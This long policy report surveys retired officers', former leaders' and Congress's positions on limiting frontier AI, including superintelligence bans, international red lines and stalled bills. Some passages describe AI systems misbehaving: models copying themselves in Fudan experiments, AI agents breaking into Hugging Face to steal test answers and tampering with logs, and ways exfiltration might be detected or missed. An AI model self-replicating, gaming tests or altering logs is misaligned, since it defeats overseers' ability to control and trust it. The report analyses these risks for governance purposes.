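Santomauro's best example is the US Navy's SUBSAFE safety programme, created within months of the submarine Thresher sinking in 1963 with 129 men aboard. The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under the programme. This is good evidence for strict certification but not for a ban, since the Navy kept building submarines in competition with the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War. The Navy also changed its rules only after losing a crew, and Browne argues that superintelligence may not allow a second attempt. Santomauro wants independent audits, human control over the use of force, and money for the testing and verification that international agreements will need, but he does not ask for a prohibition.

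Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, takes a similar position. He co-wrote the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government or still did. Shanahan and his co-author point out that specialists disagree about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered, and about what form it would take. They warn AI companies that releasing models faster without better ways to test them means "finding out the hard way" who was right. They recommend building testing capacity inside and outside government.

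The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. They were also asked how much risk of a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people they would accept to maintain US leadership in AI. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above their own limit.

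The 61% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it includes anyone who estimates the risk at 5% and would accept 5%, and that person may be content to carry on. More than 93% of the respondents had also worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are probably not typical of military officers or spies. But they answered before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and that disclosure may have made some of them more pessimistic.

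### The case for staying ahead

*The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), a Washington Post column by a former White House speechwriter, argues that a freeze would give Beijing the advantage. It relies on Chris Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee who is now president of Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons. During the Cold War, if the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could build them faster. Brose thinks AI is different because better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that fell behind might find it "impossible" to catch up. He wants developers to be as careful as humanly possible, but says the United States cannot slow down.

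Whether a lead is permanent depends on how self-improvement works. If American and Chinese AI both doubled in ability every six months, a country one year behind would stay one year behind, which is bad but not hopeless. The lead would be permanent only if stronger systems also improved at a faster rate and the follower couldn't steal or copy them. That could happen, but it would require AI to take over much of its own development, and Browne thinks people would lose control if that happened. Brose explains why it would be terrible for China to reach that point first, but not how the United States would control what it had built.

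PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* offers a way to sort out these positions. Sullivan, who was President Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, another former Biden administration official, have described eight possible worlds based on three yes-or-no questions: whether superintelligence is close, whether it is hard to catch up with the leader, and whether China is racing for it. Brose's argument holds only if the answers to the second and third are yes. If China isn't racing for superintelligence, an American sprint might start the race.

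Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, said in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that he is sceptical of the concept of superintelligence because AI is "spiky", or very good at some tasks and poor at others. He complains that officials use the expected arrival of superintelligence as an excuse for passivity when AI is already changing how people attack and defend software. He wants the military to adapt faster to the AI that already exists.

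Some of the retired officers who talk about an AI race are discussing military adoption or national control of AI, not superintelligence. Roughead, a former chief of naval operations, wants the armed forces to put AI into their programmes and equipment before China overtakes them (*When it comes to military AI, there is no second place*). Dees (2026) argues in *A retired general's warning* that America can't fight an AI arms race with technology it doesn't control, meaning control by the country rather than the ability to stop a machine from disobeying. Someone could agree with both and still sign the statement.

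In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall describes two races: a familiar one with China for economic and military supremacy, and one towards superintelligence, which he calls "alien to our strategic thinking". Separating them makes it possible to compete in the first while staying out of the second. This is difficult in practice because the same companies, chips and general-purpose models serve both. A ban on superintelligence would need a line somewhere between a very good military assistant and a system that nobody can control, and the military would keep asking to move it.

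Any joint halt would also need verification, or the country that obeyed would lose to the one that cheated. Satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. This is a serious objection to halting now, but a weaker one to working on inspections, which Santomauro and others want governments to fund. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who worked on foreign investment and national security, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies' competing incentives could also make a slowdown unlikely.

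### Sabotage and false alarms

If Brose is right that a lost lead can never be regained, the case for racing is stronger, but the race is also more dangerous, because the country in second place has a strong reason to stop the leader before it finishes. It could secretly damage a training run or, in the extreme case, attack the data centre.

Fear of sabotage might also restrain both sides, much as fear of retaliation has restrained nuclear powers. But this works only if each government can tell what the other is building. Otherwise it may attack because it misjudged the other's work, or miss a project it would have wanted to stop.

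*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) describes how an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. Although people were supervising the model the whole time, the report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

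Retired officials worry most about such errors when nuclear weapons are involved. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons. He discussed with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez what an AI would have done in place of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, has asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were worse than people but faster.

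AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* replies that leaders do not want to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. An American president who proposed doing so would face voters who mostly distrust AI, and in China the authority to launch belongs to one man. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 96% of the security professionals surveyed said humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

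However, having a human make the final decision doesn't help much if the information they receive is wrong. Shanahan notes in his foreword that AI is spreading through the sensors, warning systems and decision aids around nuclear command, even though launch decisions remain off limits. Among the 42 specialists who answered the nuclear questions, 62% listed wrong or ambiguous AI recommendations among their top three risks, and the same share listed people trusting AI too readily when time is short.

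This is a good argument for strict rules on military AI, but a poor one for banning superintelligence. The model in the ship incident was an ordinary one that made something up. Biddle uses the case to argue that warnings about rogue AI distract from how armed forces already use AI.

### Why they speak after leaving office

Serving officials have to defend government policy. In September, days after Jacob Coxon's warning, a senior Pentagon official publicly rejected it (Claims Journal, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning*, 2026). The following week, *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, reported the department's position that slowing down would give America's adversaries an opening. A serving officer who publicly contradicted that position would risk their career, a risk Mullen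 doesn't face because he is retired.

The Institute for Security and Technology found "strong consensus" for mandatory regulation in the anonymous answers it collected, and observed that few of the respondents call for it publicly. The clearest figure behind the claim of consensus is that 93% of 42 cybersecurity specialists wanted mandatory rules on AI's cybersecurity risks. Plenty of people who want those rules would oppose a pause, so this isn't evidence that many serving officials secretly favour a halt.

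Retirement also has a drawback. Browne left the Ministry of Defence in 2008 and Mullen left the military in 2011, long before today's models existed. Their knowledge of how governments behave when they fear a rival is valuable, but like everyone else, they rely on scientists to judge whether anyone can control a superintelligent system.

Several of the most active figures on either side have ties to a company or a campaign.

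| Person | Former post | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| Des Browne | UK defence secretary | Adviser at ControlAI; vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Mark Beall | Pentagon director of AI strategy and policy | AI Policy Network, an advocacy group |
| Jack Shanahan | US Air Force lieutenant general | Co-wrote the foreword to a survey that the Future of Life Institute funded |
| Chris Brose | Staff director, Senate Armed Services Committee | President of Anduril |

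Brose has the clearest financial interest, since his company sells the kind of weapons that governments buy in an AI arms race. Browne has a role at ControlAI, which RUSI's profile of him, *Lord Des Browne*, mentions but his article does not. The article's warning that superintelligent systems would compromise national security closely follows the wording of ControlAI's campaign statement, which Browne backed. He worked on nuclear disarmament for many years, and there is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but legislators shouldn't count his article and ControlAI's briefings as two independent assessments.

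The data centre moratorium bill in Congress quotes the statement in its findings. The bill's sponsors already wanted a halt, so this shows only that they found the statement useful. Brose's worry about China has spread further, with senators from both parties raising it at Hawley's September hearing. Slotkin's December plan draws on both positions by pairing a pause with an end to chip sales to China.

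## What have former heads of state and diplomats asked governments to agree?

A month before the Statement on Superintelligence appeared, a different group of former leaders and officials asked governments to forbid certain uses and behaviours of AI everywhere. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced their appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. It urges governments "to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but leaves the choice of red lines to them.

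Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, organised the Call with a research centre at Berkeley. They left out the word "extinction" because they expected it to put off most of the former heads of state, and wrote about losing meaningful human control instead. ControlAI later got more than 100 British politicians to sign a text containing the word, so the organisers may have been too cautious, though former heads of state could be harder to persuade.

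### The signatories

Four signatories have led a country: former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Francisco Sagasti of Peru, and former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta. Former ministers include Yanis Varoufakis (finance, Greece), Maria João Rodrigues (employment, Portugal) and Brice Lalonde (environment, France).

The diplomats include Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the UN General Assembly, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Üzümcü's experience is especially relevant because the OPCW checks whether countries obey a worldwide ban.

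The launch announcement, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed nine former heads of state or ministers among more than 200 signatories. The campaign now has 11 among more than 300. Some signatories still hold office or work in the industry, including Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese AI developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. These signatures are useful evidence that people on both sides of the US-China AI race can accept the idea of red lines, but none of these signatories can commit the American or Chinese government.

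Robinson and Santos also belong to The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. In an early statement on the technology, The Elders warned that without proper global regulation, AI's rapid progress "poses an existential threat to humanity". In 2024, The Elders and the Future of Life Institute asked leaders in an open letter, *Long view leadership on existential threats*, to start building global governance of AI.

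The latest appeal, The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), came out on 27 March. Its other signatories include three more former prime ministers, Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Elbegdorj Tsakhia of Mongolia. They reject the arguments that technology moves too fast to regulate, that companies will regulate themselves, and that competition between countries matters more than public safety. They ask for urgent regulation, but not for a pause, a ban or a specific red line. Their main concerns are weapons, human rights and the environment, so a government could satisfy much of the declaration without limiting frontier models.

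### What a red line would forbid

The red lines campaign gives examples without endorsing any of them. The table shows eight.

| Example | Who would have to obey |
|---|---|
| No AI control over launching nuclear weapons | Nuclear-armed states |
| No weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Armed forces and arms makers |
| No social scoring or mass surveillance with AI | Governments and police |
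| No AI that poses as a human without saying so | Companies that run chatbots |
| No AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction | AI developers |
| No uncontrolled release of hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | AI developers |
| No AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human permission | AI developers |
| No AI that people can't shut down at once after losing control of it | AI developers |

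The first four restrict how people use AI, and companies could obey them while building models as fast as they do now. The other four concern what a system can do, so they could stop a company from developing or releasing that system.

Developers know before training whether a run will exceed a compute cap, but they may not know until afterwards whether the model has crossed a red line on behaviour. Unlike a pause, a red line is permanent and leaves everything else legal.

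But a red line could halt development altogether if regulators demanded proof that a model would never copy itself. Krishnamoorthi's proposed AGI Safety Act could have the same effect.

### How a red line becomes binding

The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the campaign's precedents, is a good guide to the steps in making a treaty. Negotiators spent more than a decade on the text, which defines a chemical weapon and lists the substances that inspectors need to track. Countries began signing it in January 1993, but it took effect only in April 1997, after 65 of them had ratified it, or formally agreed to be bound. In the United States, ratifying a treaty requires two thirds of the Senate, more than the 60 votes that most bills need.

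Members of the convention must make chemical weapons a crime at home. OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants and check what countries have declared. If a country breaks the rules, the other members can suspend its rights or refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

The red lines campaign proposes a similar arrangement for AI. A treaty would set the prohibitions, and an international body modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, would check compliance. National governments would license advanced AI systems, require safety audits and punish violations. The penalties would therefore depend on national laws of the kind Congress has not yet passed.

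Nobody could realistically have completed all this in 15 months, and the campaign planned for less than its headline demand. Its goal for the end of 2026 was either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing governments launching them. The French version of the Global Call for AI Red Lines calls for an "accord politique international" (international political agreement), which would put pressure on governments but would not be legally binding.

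The United States and China already have one red line of this weaker kind. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement has no inspections and no penalties.

### Working through one line: AI that copies itself

The campaign gives the example of prohibiting systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". It credits the idea to a meeting in Beijing of Chinese and Western scientists, who published IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

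The words "capable of" would make the line very strict. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told a Meta model and an Alibaba model to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. Both had access to their own files, and copying files is an ordinary computer skill. Anyone can download these models, so a literal ban would have come too late to prevent their release.

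The phrase "explicit human authorization" allows too much. A criminal who tells a model to copy itself onto other people's computers has authorised it, so the model would not break the rule. The rule should require permission from both the developer and the owner of the computer that receives the copy.

A treaty would also have to define what counts as a copy. Counting copies of a model's parameters, the obvious method, would miss cases where an AI agent starts another agent that uses the same model over the internet. Companies routinely run agents this way, and no parameters are copied.

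A workable rule might define a breach as an AI system setting up a copy of itself that can keep running on a computer, unless both the developer and the computer's owner have given permission. Inspectors could investigate a breach because it would be an event. Developers would also need to test models before release to prevent breaches.

Testers could put a model on a sealed network with access to its own parameters and see whether it can get hold of a second computer, move the files there and start the copy. If the model fails, that is only weak evidence that it won't copy itself in use. Suppose a model copies itself without permission in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss this about 90% of the time, yet a company running a million tasks a day would have about 100 breaches in that day.

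Developers could also watch for large transfers out of their data centres. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and copying it out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than two hours. A limit on outgoing traffic would therefore catch or slow many escapes. It wouldn't help with a model whose parameters are already public, since a new copy could download them.

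Once a copy is running elsewhere, finding it depends on cloud companies, victims and honest reports from developers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face interfered with logs, so inspectors would need records that the AI system cannot alter. But that attack might not have crossed this line, because the agents broke in to steal test answers. It might not have crossed the line on hacking either, unless Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure.

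### What governments have done before the deadline

The deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments have not agreed on a list of red lines. The table compares the campaign's plan with the results so far.

| Planned step | Result |
|---|---|
| The UN's scientific panel on AI describes clear, checkable red lines | The panel published briefs on other subjects, including the risks of AI agents |
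| Governments endorse the first red lines at India's summit in February 2026 | The campaign held a workshop there but reports no endorsement |
| The UN's Global Dialogue defines red lines in July | It brought in 111 countries that had never joined a discussion on AI |
| A resolution or ministerial statement starts treaty talks by the end of 2026 | Governments have issued calls for testing and cooperation |

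At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, while five did so four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

Two days earlier, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. This was less than the former presidents had asked for, but serving leaders can introduce laws and open negotiations,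 so their milder request may matter more.

The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, supported red lines and independent verification that month, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On the day of the Security Council meeting, Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that technology chief executives had also urged the UN to act.

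The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as signatories. They signed it on 9 November at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. Developers promised to have ways to shut down models, even during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate".

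The shutdown promise resembles the campaign's last example but covers only operations within the developer's control, so it probably would not cover a copy that had escaped to someone else's computer. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

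On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, asked countries to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) also reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted her government to be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. Cutting off access would protect Barbados but would not affect a model running elsewhere.

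Guterres wants countries to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Meeting that target would still put them almost 11 months past the campaign's deadline. Guterres's term ends this December, so someone else will have to keep pressing countries to act.

The next day he told the Security Council that talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons should start urgently, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. This is the most specific red line that the UN's leadership has asked countries to negotiate. Such a treaty would restrict armies but still let companies develop stronger models.

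### Objections and precedents

Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted at the launch that the Call names no red lines, while the scientists' earlier statement had asked for bans on autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and hiding abilities during tests. The organisers reply that scientists and diplomats should define the lines together. They say the same six subjects came up in all six of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Agreeing on subjects is a start, but the self-copying example shows how much work remains after that.

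The organisers answer doubts about enforcement by saying that countries have enforced international agreements before. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has overseen the destruction of all declared chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes. Some of their other precedents are less encouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it. The UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning is not binding.

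A treaty could also fail if the leading AI powers refuse to join. The campaign counts Vice President JD Vance as a supporter of binding international guardrails, but President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

The organisers reply that smaller countries agreed to ban landmines and nuclear weapons without the largest military powers. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban, and Finland left the landmine treaty in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia. An AI treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the companies it needs to control.

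The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more useful precedent because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In a message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron suggested something similar for AI, arguing that access to markets should depend on accepting the Paris declaration's principles. Losing European customers would be costly for American companies. However, manufacturers could replace the banned chemicals, while an AI company has no obvious substitute for a more powerful model. Macron's condition would also need stricter principles, because the Paris declaration contains no red line to enforce.

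## What stops an AI safety bill inside Congress?

The treaty that former presidents want would leave punishment to national laws, but by early December 2026, no bill to limit frontier models had reached the floor of either chamber of Congress. Most bills on any subject never reach the floor.

### The odds for any bill

Roughly one in 50 of the bills and joint resolutions introduced in Congress from 2021 through 2024 became law. In the 2021–22 Congress, members introduced about 15,200, of which 362 (2.4%) became public laws. In the next Congress, they introduced about 16,500, of which 274 (1.7%) did. The true rate is somewhat higher because leaders often copy the text of small bills into larger ones, and only the larger bill counts as enacted here.

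Members of the current Congress have introduced at least six bills that would limit, test or track frontier AI. If each had the usual 2% chance of becoming law, the chance that all six would fail is about 89% (0.98^6). Even with 50 such bills, the chance that none would become law is 36%. The lack of a federal law is therefore only weak evidence that Congress is especially hostile to AI safety.

Bills like these usually do better than the 2% base rate. Many sponsors introduce a bill only to show voters that they care and never push for a vote, but the FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties, and Hawley, who belongs to the Senate majority, asked for a vote on his bill. The base rate explains most of the result, but not why leaders refused to make time for AI in a month when it dominated the news.

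Congress can pass a law on AI when the subject is narrow. Cruz and Klobuchar, who have been negotiating the Senate's frontier bill, also wrote the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. The act addressed harm to identifiable victims and had the first lady's support, while a frontier bill is meant to prevent a disaster that has not happened.

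### How far the AI bills have got

Bills on powerful AI were stalling well before the alarms of 2026. *Bipartisan bill proposes blue-ribbon panel to address AI risks, regulations* (2023), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill to create a 20-member national commission on AI. The bill never got a vote. *Luján, Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023), from Sen. Ben Ray Luján's office, describes a bill that Thune, Klobuchar and four other members of the Senate Commerce Committee introduced to make higher-risk uses of AI more transparent and accountable. The committee approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. Thune became majority leader in January 2025 and has controlled the Senate's schedule since, but he and Klobuchar were still negotiating in September 2026.

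| Bill | Furthest step by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| National AI Commission Act (2023) | Introduced; died with that Congress |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (2023) | Approved by a Senate committee; died with that Congress |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Introduced September 2025 |
| Bill to write CAISI into law (Obernolte) | Approved by a House committee in June 2026 |
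| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Introduced July 2026; revised text in November |
| Kill switch bill; Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Introduced 2026 |
| Data centre moratorium; superintelligence ban | Introduced 2026 |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | In negotiation, with no published text in mid-September |
| SAFE AI Act; MONITOR Act | Draft published or bill announced in December |
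| Limits on chip exports to China | Leaders agreed to add them to the defence bill |

### The FRONTIER Act since June

Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported on 10 June that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft behind the FRONTIER Act within a week of its release. The party was split between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping regulation. A panel of House Democrats, including Lieu, was also considering which AI policies to take up if the party won the election. A party that expects to control the House in seven months has a good reason to wait, since it can then write a stronger bill and take the credit.

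Obernolte had more success with a smaller bill. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved the bill, which would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI already exists, so members could vote for the bill without deciding how much power the government should have over AI companies.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, just before the House's August break. A month later, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was still pushing for a markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He also wanted to add rules on containing models because of the Hugging Face break-in. Members normally make such changes in committee, but no markup seems to have followed, and Trahan published the November revision without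 Obernolte.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was probably not one of them. Subramanyam's request shows that it was still waiting for a markup in late August, and on 16 September Trahan and Beyer were still appealing to House leaders to act. However, the article's subheading mentions a measure with the same main duties, including incident reports and outside audits.

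The House did take up some of AI's side effects. On 3 September a subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce held a hearing on drinking water bills, partly because data centres use so much water. On 16 September the full House passed a bill on data centres' electricity costs, according to an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast. The bill would require state regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need. Water and electricity already have regulators, members hear about them from angry voters at home, and neither issue required anyone to decide how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

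### The September recess

Speaker Mike Johnson decided how the House would respond to the September panic. Solender reported that Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before leaving for a six-week recess lasting until after the election. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some Democrats asked him to keep the House in session until it passed AI safeguards. Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules.

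A long recess before an election is normal, and Democrats had no bill ready to pass, so staying in Washington might have produced little except speeches. But Johnson could have held a quick vote on the FRONTIER Act. Under suspension of the rules, the House can pass a bill after 40 minutes of debate, without a committee markup or amendments, if two thirds of those voting agree. The bill might have fallen short because it still overrode some state laws, but a vote would have shown voters before the election who supported it.

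Members can also force a vote against a speaker's wishes by collecting 218 signatures on a discharge petition. Thomas Massie and Ro Khanna did this in November 2025 to get a vote on releasing the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein. However, a bill normally has to spend 30 legislative days in committee first, which made a petition too slow for a bill introduced in late July. Republicans who sign a petition also defy their own leaders, and few would do that for a bill their committee had not examined.

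### Delays in the Senate

The first obstacle in the Senate was scheduling. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, cancelled an AI markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation, Stan reported. In September he said the committee might still hold one. Child safety has support in both parties, so he may have been sincere about his priorities, but the cancellation shows that a committee chair can delay legislation without voting against it.

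Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that month, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and that recent attacks by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger. They needed the leaders' help because neither could schedule a markup in a full committee. Hawley chaired only a subcommittee, and Blumenthal was in the minority.

The Senate majority leader can bypass the committees and bring a bill straight to the floor. But unless all 100 senators agree to move faster, the Senate usually needs 60 votes to start debating a bill and 60 again to end the debate. Each of these votes comes after a waiting period and can be followed by up to 30 more hours of debate, so a contested bill can take a week or more. Majority Leader Thune was negotiating a rival bill, which probably made him less willing to spend a week on this one.

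Solender points out that big bipartisan laws, such as the 2022 gun safety law, now tend to follow crises. That May, a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Congress passed the law a month later, with 15 Republican votes in the Senate, after decades of failure. The Hugging Face break-in didn't have the same effect, and an obvious reason is that nobody died. Supporters of AI limits want Congress to act before a disaster, when it is least likely to act.

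### Which committee is in charge of AI?

Several House committees share jurisdiction over AI. Energy and Commerce describes its jurisdiction as the broadest of any House committee that writes policy, but the Science Committee handles CAISI's parent agency, Homeland Security handles cyberattacks, and Judiciary handles liability and antitrust. A bill that contains audits, penalties and limits on state law can need several chairs to approve it, or at least agree not to object, and any of them can delay it. The Senate AI Working Group, which Schumer led, did not solve this problem in its 2024 roadmap, because it mostly left the existing committees to write the laws.

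Several Democrats now want a new committee.

| Who | Proposed body | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu | Bipartisan select committee, if Democrats won the House | Pitched privately by mid-September |
| Sen. Ben Ray Luján (New Mexico) | Bipartisan Senate select committee | 29 September |
| Gallego | Bipartisan Senate select committee | Autumn 2026 |
| Hickenlooper | Senate select committee | 19 November |
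| Van Hollen | Bipartisan joint committee | 23 November |
| Slotkin | Bipartisan joint committee | 7 December |

A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject, while a joint committee has members from both chambers. Luján argued that Congress needs a dedicated body to keep pace with AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Sen. Gallego's version has a very long list of subjects, including national security, jobs, children, privacy, elections and energy, according to a release from his office. A committee with that much to do could easily spend two years on hearings and never get to frontier models.

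The most important detail is whether the new body could approve bills. Many select committees can't, including the House China committee, which holds hearings and publishes recommendations while other committees decide what happens to its bills. Senator Hickenlooper wrote that a select committee should have "power and resources" and could complement the existing ones, but that doesn't settle whether it could approve bills. If it could only study AI, a bill would still need the approval of the same committee chairs.

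Slotkin is clearer: she asks for a joint committee "with full power to pass laws" and cites what Congress did with nuclear energy in the 1940s. Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946. The committee couldn't pass laws itself, but its nine senators and nine representatives could send identical bills to both chambers for a vote, and no other committee had authority over the subject. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

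That history also shows that Congress can move fast. The Senate set up a special committee on atomic energy in October 1945, less than three months after Hiroshima, and its bill became law the next August. A new committee doesn't have to delay a bill if its members agree that their job is to write a law. However, the joint committee later grew close to the nuclear industry, and critics accused it of promoting nuclear power instead of supervising it. Congress abolished the committee in 1977. A single AI committee would carry the same risk, because companies would have only about 20 members to win over.

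Ted Cruz and the Oregon Democrat Ron Wyden have both objected to creating a new committee. Each is his party's senior member on a committee that could lose work to it, Cruz on Commerce and Wyden on Finance. Keeping the work in existing committees also has a practical advantage, because they have experienced staff and know the agencies they oversee. A new committee would have to build that knowledge while AI kept advancing.

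The Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, considers automated AI research an urgent threat and argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that such a committee is the best hope for action. But a new committee takes time to set up, which is a weakness in a plan to address an urgent threat.

Van Hollen's plan partly avoids this problem. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he would move existing bipartisan bills through the Senate while a joint committee worked on longer-term rules. He also wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control, whereas Hickenlooper would only "consider" a ban. Van Hollen said the Senate "moves like a glacier" and blamed its existing rules.

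Schumer's office replied that he had been working for months with the incoming Democratic chairs so that they could "hit the ground running" in January. His approach relies on the committees that Van Hollen considers too slow. Senate Democrats will choose between the two men when they elect a majority leader. Giella cites a tally of 16 senators for Schumer and six for Van Hollen, with most undecided. Sanders and Slotkin support Van Hollen.

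Trump could not veto a new committee, because the Senate can create a select committee by itself and the two chambers can create a joint one by a resolution that doesn't go to the president. Senate Republicans could still filibuster either resolution by refusing to let debate end, so Democrats would probably need some Republican help even to create a committee.

### The vote count in January 2027

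Democrats had at least 54 Senate seats the morning after the election. The best estimate is 56, because Hickenlooper wrote two weeks later that they could hold as many as 56, and the tally in the leadership race accounts for about that many senators. The House figure of about 255 is also an estimate. The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats, including the independents who caucus with them, vote yes.

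| Vote | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | About 255 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 54 to 56 | 4 to 6 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | About 255 | About 35 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 54 to 56 | 11 to 13 |

House Democrats could pass a bill without the votes of 37 of their own members. Deciding which bills to bring up is harder. Frank Pallone, who is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, would have a large say in that decision, and the worries he stated in July were about electricity, air and water.

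It looks possible to find four to six Republican senators who would back a testing bill. Hawley already has such a bill. Todd Young of Indiana pressed the White House for more oversight in September and warned that AI attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). Thune and Cruz have been negotiating over a power to block models, though they may lose interest if Democrats insist on keeping state laws.

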